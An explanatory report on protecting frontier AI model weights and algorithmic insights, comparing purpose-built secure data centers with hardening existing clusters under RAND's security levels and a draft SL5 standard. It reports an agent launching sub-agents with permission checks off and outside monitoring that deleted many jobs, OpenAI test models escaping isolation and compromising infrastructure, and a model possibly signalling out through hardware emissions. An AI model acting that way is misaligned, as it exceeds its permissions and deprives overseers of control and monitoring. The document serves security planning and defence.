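# Building new secure AI campuses or hardening existing AI infrastructure

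## What is being protected, and how protection is rated

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to decide how to protect those models from theft by foreign intelligence services. They can build new data centers and research networks designed for security from the start, or add protection to the computers, offices and code they already use. Some security researchers prefer a mixture, with a small, very secure core inside an otherwise unchanged operation. Which approach makes sense depends a good deal on what a thief would want, where it is kept, and how capable the thief is.

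### Weights and insights

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers called *model weights*, which take up terabytes in a large model. The weights hold what the model has learned, and a comparatively short program does arithmetic with them to turn a question into an answer. During training, thousands of AI accelerators (specialized chips, such as GPUs) process enormous quantities of text for weeks or months, adjusting the weights little by little until the model predicts the text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and so on. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

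Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are now old and prices have changed, but the gap remains, which is why weights are worth stealing. A thief who copies them avoids the expense of data collection, failed experiments and training. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which an expert may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough chips to run the model. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's filters or monitoring.

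Stealing a model's weights differs from using the model without permission because a company can cancel someone's access but not a copy of the weights on their machines. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model over the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key provided a route to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights.

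*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques behind a model, such as how to arrange the network, clean the data, improve the model after its first training run, and run it efficiently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable insights, including the attention mechanism behind nearly all current language models, are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. A thief who steals insights rather than weights gets no finished model to run, but can build the next several models better if they already have chips, data and good engineers.

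### From the laptop to the data center

A researcher's laptop contains many of a lab's insights, because it holds experimental code, notes and results and gives access to the company's chat and documents. At a competently run lab it holds no weights, because even the second of RAND's five security levels confines them to servers. But it does hold logins that an attacker could use to reach the weights. The breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had patched the flaw more than two years earlier.

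The laptop connects to the office network, which in practice is a mix of wifi, video calls, shared documents, messaging tools and a login service that lets staff into all of them. Insights accumulate there in slide decks and conversations. Outside vendors run many of these services, so the network inherits the vendors' weaknesses. In 2022, the hacker group Lapsus$ got into Okta, a firm that manages logins for other firms, and gained a way into 366 companies.

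The next asset is the code repository, the shared store for a lab's software. It contains the training recipes and the model's architecture, and it is the fullest record of many insights. It also affects the security of the weights, because code merged there can end up running on the machines that hold them. Much of that code comes from strangers, since open-source packages make up a large share of most organizations' software, often the majority. In 2024, engineers discovered a deliberate backdoor targeting a common Linux remote-login tool.

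Jobs go from the repository to the cluster, which is thousands of accelerators joined into one computer by fast networks. The weights exist there in working form, spread across the memory of many chips, and the training software periodically saves complete copies in case of a crash. More copies are made after that. RAND's researchers considered five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. The public service has to stay online, so it can't use the simplest defense, an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside.

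The data center houses the cluster, along with its guards, power supply and cooling plant. It often has a landlord, since cloud companies own much of the computing. Threats at this level include physical attacks, such as planting a device or picking up the electromagnetic and power-line signals that equipment gives off while it works. Countermeasures against the interception of these signals are called emanations security, or TEMPEST. Attackers can also get in through building systems. Intruders entered the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

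Weights therefore collect at the data-center end of this chain, and insights at the laptop end. Weights are huge, and few people need to read them in raw form, so they can stay on a small number of machines. Insights are in documents and people's heads, and a stronger building protects them only if the researchers move in too.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably withstand the class with the same number.

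| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with less skill and far more access | Up to $1 million |
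| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

The tenfold increase in money in the last column understates the step from SL3 to SL4. A state operation has legal cover, access to communications networks, and tools developed for earlier targets, so each new operation costs the state much less than it would cost anyone starting from nothing. The top cyber powers can also mount more than 100 OC4-class operations a year, so a lab that stops at SL3 is exposed to a foreign service's routine work even if the lab is not a special priority.

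The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. The other five cover attacks on AI software itself, wiretaps and side channels, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people, whom an adversary may bribe, blackmail or train to apply for a job. Experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with it against an average technology company. They rated eight of the 38 as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, and a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have thought about these. Strong defenses against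 one group of attacks also don't make up for weak defenses against another, so excellent software security does little to stop an employee who is a spy.

SL1 and SL2 consist of good practice done thoroughly: prompt updates, hardware security keys, guarded data centers, and weights kept on a limited number of monitored servers. SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already be inside. It calls for centralizing the weights, limiting authorized staff to software that makes copying them difficult, running an insider-threat program, sweeping the premises for planted devices, and keeping two independent layers of defense.

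SL4 no longer allows reliance on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Hardware has to cap how fast data can leave the weight store. The cap works because weight files are large. At an illustrative rate of one megabit per second, two terabytes would take about six months to get out. SL4 also requires four independent layers of protection and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip and can prove which code is running there. SL5 raises the number of layers to eight and adds a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use, supervised access for everyone, severe limits on who may supply hardware and software, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

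The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 varied widely. At one extreme was the view that SL3 measures would hold off everyone, and at the other that nothing seriously hinders a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most over the measures that would do the most damage to productivity and company culture. RAND said its benchmarks were meant to help with calibration and were not a compliance regime. A lab's "SL3" is therefore an informed judgment, and two competent reviewers could differ on it.

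Still, the levels explain why people argue about whether new buildings are needed. A company can meet most of SL3 in its existing buildings through software, rules and hiring. According to RAND, SL4 may require changes to how data centers are set up, and SL5 requires rethinking how companies build them, with some of the work taking years.

### Retrofits, purpose-built sites and security debt

A *retrofit* adds protection to a building, network or codebase that is already designed or in use. Much of what Anthropic does to protect its model weights fits that description. The company's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. They include limits on outbound bandwidth, two-person approval for access, lists of permitted programs, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts.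 Engineers can add controls like these to systems that are already running.

The planners of a *purpose-built secure campus* specify its protection before construction, then design the buildings, networks and hardware to provide it. The clearest example so far is a paper design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* for a facility that only runs trained models. The design splits the facility into strict partitions, uses data diodes (devices that physically let data pass in one direction only), and leaves out every feature the job does not need.

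*Security debt* means the weaknesses that remain in systems and working habits because an organization put speed first, and that are harder to remove later. The August report describes an example in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to launch sub-agents with their permission checks switched off and outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how the problem was discovered. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check. No outsider was involved, though an intruder on the same cluster could have exploited the same gap.

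### Models that do AI research

What a thief gains from stolen weights depends on what the model can do, and models have started to do some of the work of AI development. Anthropic reported in August that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI help makes its research significantly faster, though it did not think the pace had yet doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company also has a stronger, internal-only model called Model 2. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in capability, according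 to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A model that can do AI research complicates the comparison between weights and insights. Stolen weights ordinarily give a thief one model, which goes out of date as others advance. With a model that can do research, the thief can also find new insights and train successors. That takes a lot of computing power, so the thieves who gain most are those with many chips but no comparable model, such as a well-funded state program. Security matters even more for a model the developer doesn't release, such as Model 2. Usage filters and customer checks are irrelevant without customers, so whether anyone else can run it depends almost entirely on Anthropic's security.

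### Where the leading labs stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. The difference hardly matters against a capable state, but it does against a criminal syndicate, which SL3 is meant to stop.

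The rating relies on unnamed people, and outsiders cannot check it, but it agrees with what Anthropic had already written about itself. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic said its current protections, which it calls ASL-3 on its own scale, aim to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that attack with chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of stopping those attackers.

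ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse, but their requirements differ. RAND includes insiders, up to and including a senior member of the research team, among the threats SL3 must cover, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on that point alone. It is also hard for outsiders to judge how well the ten controls work in practice, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without indicating which six.

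Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. New computing capacity is coming online at several providers whose security is not equally mature, and models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. The company's own precautions also make stealing the weights more attractive, because tighter customer checks and barriers to training a rival model on Claude's outputs make it harder to get the model's abilities legitimately.

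## The case for building new, secure sites

The main argument for designing security in before construction is that buildings are hard to change once computers are running inside them. Some of the most important protections against a foreign intelligence service depend on how far the building stands from the road, what its walls contain, and how power and cables get in.

Two groups have made the argument at length. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project inside the Institute for Security and Technology, began work in March 2025 with security staff from AI labs, data center operators, chip companies and former government specialists. It aims to make SL5 achievable for any US lab that wants it. Its main product so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, a preliminary draft published in March 2026. The other group, a think tank called the Institute for AI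 Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich addressed mainly to Western governments.

### Why the decision comes early

Some protections are easier to build in while an operator is still choosing the site, the shell, the power supply and the cable routes. Radio shielding, for example, has to surround a room without a gap, so adding it to a finished hall means fitting it behind and beneath equipment that is already running. Software controls, such as Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth, are easier to add later.

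The fixed protections also take the longest to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues focused version 0.1 of the standard on requirements with long lead times, chiefly building facilities, procuring hardware and developing skills inside the organization. They left most ordinary security controls for later versions. They warn that the slow items "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

The main use case for SL5 in the draft is a company close to fully automating its AI research, because by then most of a model's value lies in what it can do inside the lab, and a rival state has strong reason to steal or sabotage it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on the default path will probably reach that point before they reach SL5. If construction takes years and the need becomes clear only months ahead, a lab has to decide to build long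 before it can be sure of needing the site. The task force therefore discusses keeping the option open by paying now for the slow parts, so that a lab could switch on the rest within about six months of choosing to.

Building protection into a new site works like insurance. Suppose, using invented figures, that shielding and filtered power add $50 million to the cost of a new hall, while adding them to a finished hall costs $200 million, including the value of computing time lost during the work. Building them in from the start is then cheaper on average if the chance of ever needing them is above one in four. A lab that waits would also run unprotected during the retrofit, which lowers that threshold.

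The phrase "on short notice" is the weak point of the argument, because a lab with three or four years of warning could retrofit a good deal. Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, thinks labs will get very little warning. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart said the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably about three years late already.

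According to IAPS, American data center operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it on AI data centers. For a company that has already decided to build a new hall, the extra cost of security is only the difference between building it with protection and without. IAPS thinks companies left alone will choose too little protection, because a breach also harms national security and competitors, and the breached company doesn't bear that harm.

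Drawing on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich conclude that building security in from the outset is "simpler, more cost-effective, and sometimes necessary" compared with adding it after design and construction are finished. The word "sometimes" suggests that many protections can be added later, though at higher cost and with more difficulty. The executive summary doesn't quantify the savings or list which protections must be built in from the start, so the claim rests on expert judgment. The study covers security that depends on how operators plan, construct and run data centers, and leaves out decisions about how companies develop and deploy models. It therefore offers little on protecting the laptops and chat channels where most algorithmic insights sit.

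Some engineers go further and doubt that an ordinary facility can ever get far enough by adding controls. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, described an exercise in designing an AI data center to withstand a state. Steve Comer works at RAND, and William Young co-developed the method they applied, which starts from the losses an organization can't accept and works down to what each part of the system must never do. They pruned every unnecessary step and feature, and they settled five things before discussing any particular control:

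- the service could tolerate delays and interruptions
- the software would stay fixed, with no networking
- the design would be custom and serve a single purpose
- only restricted physical materials could enter
- almost nobody would work on site

Two practitioners concluded in a short slide deck that the "general purpose + controls" approach to security "has limited upside". The deck includes no measured comparison, so this is their considered view. Thiergart similarly argued in 2025 that every extra feature gives an attacker something more to work with. RAND's design for an inference-only facility also depends on restricting what the site does, and its researchers think such a facility could be built today with proven technology. A site that already runs many kinds of work for many people would struggle to give up enough of them to meet such restrictions.

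### Land, zones and walls

The draft standard takes most of its facility rules from ICD 705, the US directive on building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms used for the most sensitive classified information. Thiergart and colleagues adapted the rules for private companies by replacing classified information with model weights and related secrets, and the government official who approves the room with the company's own security chief. A lab that only wants to protect weights and cryptographic keys needs a different subset of the ICD 705 rules from one that also fears sabotage or the theft of algorithmic insights.

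Rooms that comply with ICD 705 are expensive even for companies used to them. The Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 30* (2026), a publication for people starting careers in security, mentions the "significant price tag" of compliance and reports that most companies spent much of 2025 working out which of their secure areas they needed.

**Site selection and layered perimeters.** The draft calls for "security in depth", meaning several barriers outside the protected rooms, such as a perimeter fence, controls at the building entrance and restricted areas inside. Each barrier gives guards another chance to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches anything valuable. Developers should plan for these barriers when choosing the land, because a building that fronts onto a public street has no room for the outer ones.

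Distance also weakens the signals that equipment gives off. *Tempest / Data Security*, from the electrical engineers' professional body IEEE, notes that their power falls with the square of the distance. A listener at a fence 200 meters from the hall would get a sixteenth of the power available at 50 meters. An operator can buy the surrounding land cheaply while it is empty, but perhaps not at all once neighbors have built on it.

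The choice of country also matters, more than it once did. IAPS warned that energy shortages and slow permitting would push many AI data centers outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable. *Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The US government may make the choice for American companies, as President Trump is looking to ban them from building AI data centers abroad, according to Hale (2026) in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*.

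The most secure site may be the hardest to staff. Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert because none of them want to go. The draft deals with this by letting the protected network, called the SL5 Network, reach several places, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Every one of those places has to meet the same facility rules, so even a lab that builds an ideal campus in the desert would still have to build or convert protected rooms in town. The standard requires rooms of a certain kind, wherever they are, and doesn't require a campus.

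The draft divides space into Red Zones, which hold every system with a network path to protected information, and Black Zones, which have no such path. A single building can contain both, as long as their networks are completely separate. The rule is meant to stop intruders from reaching protected information through an unimportant device or account. In the Target breach, for instance, intruders got onto the network with credentials stolen from a heating and cooling contractor.

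The architect of a new building can draw the security boundary first and route power, cooling and network equipment around it, whereas everyone in an existing building often shares the same equipment. The draft leaves open how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression between separate Red Zones. Accelerators need cooling at least as much as supermarkets do, and attackers have targeted supermarket cooling. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, and the stores had to throw out stock.

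The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form one unbroken barrier, with enough soundproofing that people outside can't make out a conversation. Windows are not allowed unless a safety code requires one, in which case it must not open and must be shielded against both radio and light. Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the barrier must be treated so that it doesn't leave a gap. This is fairly ordinary work for a builder working from drawings. In a working data center, builders first have to find all the existing crossings, including those above the ceiling panels and under the raised floor, then seal or reroute each one around live equipment.

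### Signals, radios and cables

**Shielding and power conditioning.** These rules guard against signals leaking from equipment in use. IEEE describes three kinds of countermeasure, which are metal enclosures that weaken the signals, filters on power lines and cables, and distance. The draft requires shielding around Red Zones, dedicated power conditioning for them, and hardwired equipment throughout. It asks operators to build these measures into the construction as far as practicable.

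Cables are hard to secure because they can pick up signals inside the protected area and carry them beyond the fence, where someone can collect them. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, recommends placing filters at the exact boundary between red and black areas, and warns that ordinary commercial filters don't perform at the highest frequencies involved. The article promotes a filter manufacturer, which probably explains its enthusiasm for specialist products, but its advice about location makes sense. Every feed that crosses the boundary needs a filter, and an AI hall uses a lot of power, so it's much easier to plan a few large, filtered entry points before construction than to add filters to existing feeds later.

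Existing data halls probably have little protection against emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews widely used security standards and finds that they rarely recommend enough control of emanations outside classified settings. A commercial operator could follow all of them and still have an unshielded building.

For AI, the worry about side-channel leaks is mainly that they could expose small secrets such as encryption keys, rather than the weights themselves, which are enormous. A limit on outbound bandwidth defeats the theft of a file of several terabytes but not of a key that fits on one line of text. IAPS lists side-channel attacks among the neglected threats and judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. It adds that independent researchers find the hardware hard to study because the designs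 are proprietary. An operator who shields a whole hall is therefore paying a definite cost to reduce a risk of unclear size.

The draft puts the systems that handle protected weights directly in an inner zone of the SL5 Network called a Weight Enclave. Racks there need their own metal enclosures in addition to the shielding around the room. The enclosures must meet a US National Security Agency specification of 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten billion. If power falls with the square of distance, that is like moving a listener from 10 meters away to 1,000 kilometers away.

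Thiergart and colleagues give an unusual reason for the second layer, the shielded racks. An advanced model might learn to vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. The racks are useful even if this is unlikely, because they also protect against a listening device placed inside the room. They affect the design of the hall, since a sealed metal box changes how air, coolant, power and network cable reach the chips.

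Shielded racks could also weaken the case for new sites. If they were enough without shielding the whole room, a lab could install them in an existing hall. The draft currently requires shielding for both the racks and the room, but its open questions include whether racks need the full specification and whether Weight Enclaves need separation at the level of the rack, the room or the building. The answers could greatly change how much new construction SL5 requires.

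**No wireless devices.** Red Zones allow no wireless equipment, cameras, microphones or video conferencing. Technicians must physically remove or disable any built-in radios. A compromised phone or headset could otherwise carry data or conversations across an air gap. Designers of a new site can run cable to every desk, lock and sensor, and refuse building equipment that relies on radio. But this is one of the easier facility rules for an existing site to adopt. Most of the burden falls on staff, who would have to give up video calls with colleagues elsewhere and leave their phones at the door.

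The draft requires all traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone, even if encrypted, to travel through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering. Normal SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. The draft also requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the data.

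Running conduit between two buildings is much cheaper while the trenches are open than after the campus is occupied. Longer links are harder to protect, because no company can guard a cable that crosses a country. Thiergart and colleagues list as an unresolved question whether long links can be secured against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If they can't, labs would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which would make it very difficult to train one model across several sites. This is a reason to choose a site large enough to hold a whole training run.

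### Doors and alarms

**Access vestibules.** Every entrance and exit of a Red Zone has a small space between two interlocking doors, with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect when two people try to pass as one. This stops someone from following an employee in and makes a borrowed badge less useful. Inside the Red Zone, two authorized people must be present at all times. Vestibules take up floor space and have to work with the fire exits, so they're easier to include in a new building. But a contractor can add them to most existing buildings, so they're a weak argument for building a new site.

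Sensors must cover every entry point in the perimeter, with motion detection inside. When an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within 15 minutes if staff lock the protected material in approved containers when the room is empty, or within 5 minutes if it stays out in the open. A running cluster can't be locked in a container, so the five-minute rule probably applies to most AI halls. Police won't reach a rural campus that quickly, so the plan for a site far from town should include its own guard force, with a post near enough to the hall.

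### Inspecting parts before they go in

The fence, shielding and vestibule don't protect against parts that were compromised before delivery. IAPS describes attackers tampering with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. It considers parts made in China especially risky, though parts from elsewhere aren't safe either.

The draft therefore requires operators to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, and pass the same security terms down to subcontractors, including suppliers several steps removed. Operators must inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. If no acceptable supplier exists for an important component, the draft allows custom development.

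WilmerHale gives developers similar advice for a more commercial reason, to limit their exposure to new regulation and to disruption by hostile states. It tells them to trace power, cooling, control, security and network systems before buying anything, and to find out where companies design, manufacture, program, update and service the equipment, its firmware and its software. The agreement between the lawyers and the security engineers suggests these checks are becoming a normal precaution for large sites, whether or not they hold frontier models.

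Hardware inspection is much easier at a new site, because every part arrives within a known period and staff can inspect it before any model weights are present. In an older hall the records may be incomplete, and inspecting a part means taking it out of service. This advantage fades as parts fail and technicians replace them, and after a few years the new site depends on the same continuing inspection as the old one.

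A new site would also depend on the existing supply chain. Thiergart said in 2025 that there is no time to bring production onshore, so labs will need other controls to make up for parts they can't fully trust. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on selling Chinese equipment for American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Trusted Foundry program, through which the government obtains chips from vetted manufacturers, is open to private companies only for work on government contracts.

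### Influencing chips that don't exist yet

Accelerators have the longest lead times of all. Under the draft, purchase contracts must ask for security features in the chip itself. These include:

- a permanent identity that the manufacturer builds in, and protected storage for keys
- memory that the chip can close off from the server it sits in
- encrypted links between chips
- refusal to run any code without an approved signature
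- the ability to prove to a distant computer what firmware is running
- resistance to physical tampering

Together, these features let an accelerator keep its data secret even when an attacker controls the server around it or has tapped the wires. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer would test a sample to check that they work, for instance by confirming that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

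Chips on the market in March 2026 lacked necessary security features. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which relied on a protected part of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, instead of doing this themselves. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Security features take years to develop and must be included before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A lab that requests them once the chips are on sale is too late for that generation and may be too late for the next.

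Vendors may not agree to add tamper protection. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that very few companies supply the key hardware, which gives buyers little leverage. One lab is unlikely to change a vendor's plans, but several labs and a government asking together might. Labs may also be able to solve part of the problem without vendors. Even if a chip runs only approved operations, a compromised server might combine them in an order that leaks data. Labs could bundle operations into larger units and verify that none of the units leak data. This would make the software more complicated but wouldn't require any change to the chip.

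All of this supports deciding early, but it is a much weaker argument for new buildings, because labs replace their accelerators every few years anyway and can install better chips in old data halls.

It is also unclear how much trusted hardware a site needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses a different problem, how to build a data center that rival countries would all trust, and treats much of the hardware there as untrusted by default. It suggests that becoming confident that no company in the chip supply chain had introduced a weakness could take years of collaboration. But it also says several layers of standard security might be enough even with insecure AI hardware. If so, labs could reach a high level of security without waiting for the chip industry, but they would have to rely more on walls, air gaps and bandwidth limits.

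### Building to an unfinished standard

The task force calls its document a preliminary draft and expects it to change a good deal. Contributors include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. According to the acknowledgments, being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the contents.

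The draft begins with three open questions, which concern long-distance links, whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect data that an adversary has designed to corrupt a model. None of these is mainly about buildings, and even a perfect building would not resolve the last two. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five security levels, treats facilities similarly in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national program to reach SL5 and puts facility security alongside hardware, software and personnel.

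Several of the smaller questions listed in an appendix affect construction. The task force hasn't settled which emanations category a Red Zone should fall into, how strong the rack shielding has to be, or whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. It also isn't sure that self-certification means much. Under ICD 705 the government decides whether a room is good enough, but under the draft the decision would fall to the company's own security chief, whose employer has just spent a great deal of money on it.

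Official guidance won't fill the gap soon. In July, the US standards agency NIST published the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The study covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative.

The older ICD 705 is also being modernized. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has revised the directive's technical specifications before. In 2012 it dropped an encryption standard that commercial alarm systems couldn't meet. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

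A lab that accepts the lead-time argument has to commit money before it knows exactly what to build. The safer early commitments are land, distance from the fence, spare conduit, separate power entry and room for a guard post, because they are hard to add later and having more than the final standard requires does little harm. Rack shielding and the choice of encryption devices can wait until the lab knows more, provided the hall has enough floor space and cooling for them.

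## The case for hardening existing clusters and code

A new secure campus protects a lab's models only after the lab moves them there. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and until then labs will train and run several generations of models on their existing clusters. A new campus will not undo the theft of models copied before it opens.

Even a lab that has already decided to build has reason to harden its existing systems, because many of the ways thieves could get in don't depend on the building. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic listed six kinds of attack it had planned for: compromised employee devices, tampered software from suppliers, physical attacks, break-ins to cloud services, people turning limited access into wider access, and the copying of data out of its systems. Only one of the six is mainly physical, and Anthropic's examples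 of it are intruders stealing devices or planting bugs in an office, and people coercing employees. A shielded data hall wouldn't prevent any of those. The list leans toward ordinary attackers because Anthropic left states that specifically target it out of scope. Such a state has more physical options than a criminal gang, but it would still use an easier route if a lab left one open.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the companies need to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access, according to Mehta. A lab can start on all of this in its current buildings. Rosen expects these measures to slow model development, but an air gap on a purpose-built campus would slow research in much the same way.

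Companies can also speed up some retrofits when a threat changes. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they would bring their move to post-quantum encryption forward to 2027 from several years out (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026). This encryption is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The companies haven't finished the work, but few builders could promise to finish a data center years early.

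### What the labs have changed

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. It said this let it develop and refine the controls before they became necessary. It added more than 100 controls to systems that were already training and serving models, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Its contracts required companies that host its models to put equivalent controls in place, including audit logs and penetration tests, which extended part of the retrofit to other firms' data centers.

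Anthropic's list of unfinished work began with reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Retrofits naturally produce exceptions because a new rule often breaks an existing job that the company can't stop. The company then exempts that job from the rule, and an intruder can look for exempt jobs.

ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders was also broad. Anthropic counted as "sophisticated" anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It promised robust controls only against staff without such access. Some controls, such as two-person approval, make theft harder for employees with access, but Anthropic didn't claim they were enough.

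OpenAI has had to harden its research clusters quickly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encrypted weights, approval by several people, rate-limited access, and running models in sandboxes (confined environments) that restrict outbound connections by default. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models bypassed their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

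OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company hardened its research clusters. It first paused its frontier models in those clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a narrower, safer way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. Engineers strengthened the sandboxes for model-written code and separated risky workloads from the internet, so that breaking into one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to other networks. They also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when unused.

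Much of this took weeks, which supports the case for hardening, but it was also expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In mid-August many workloads for Astra, then an upcoming model, were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The intruders were the company's own models, but a foreign intelligence service that got into the same clusters could have used the same weaknesses.

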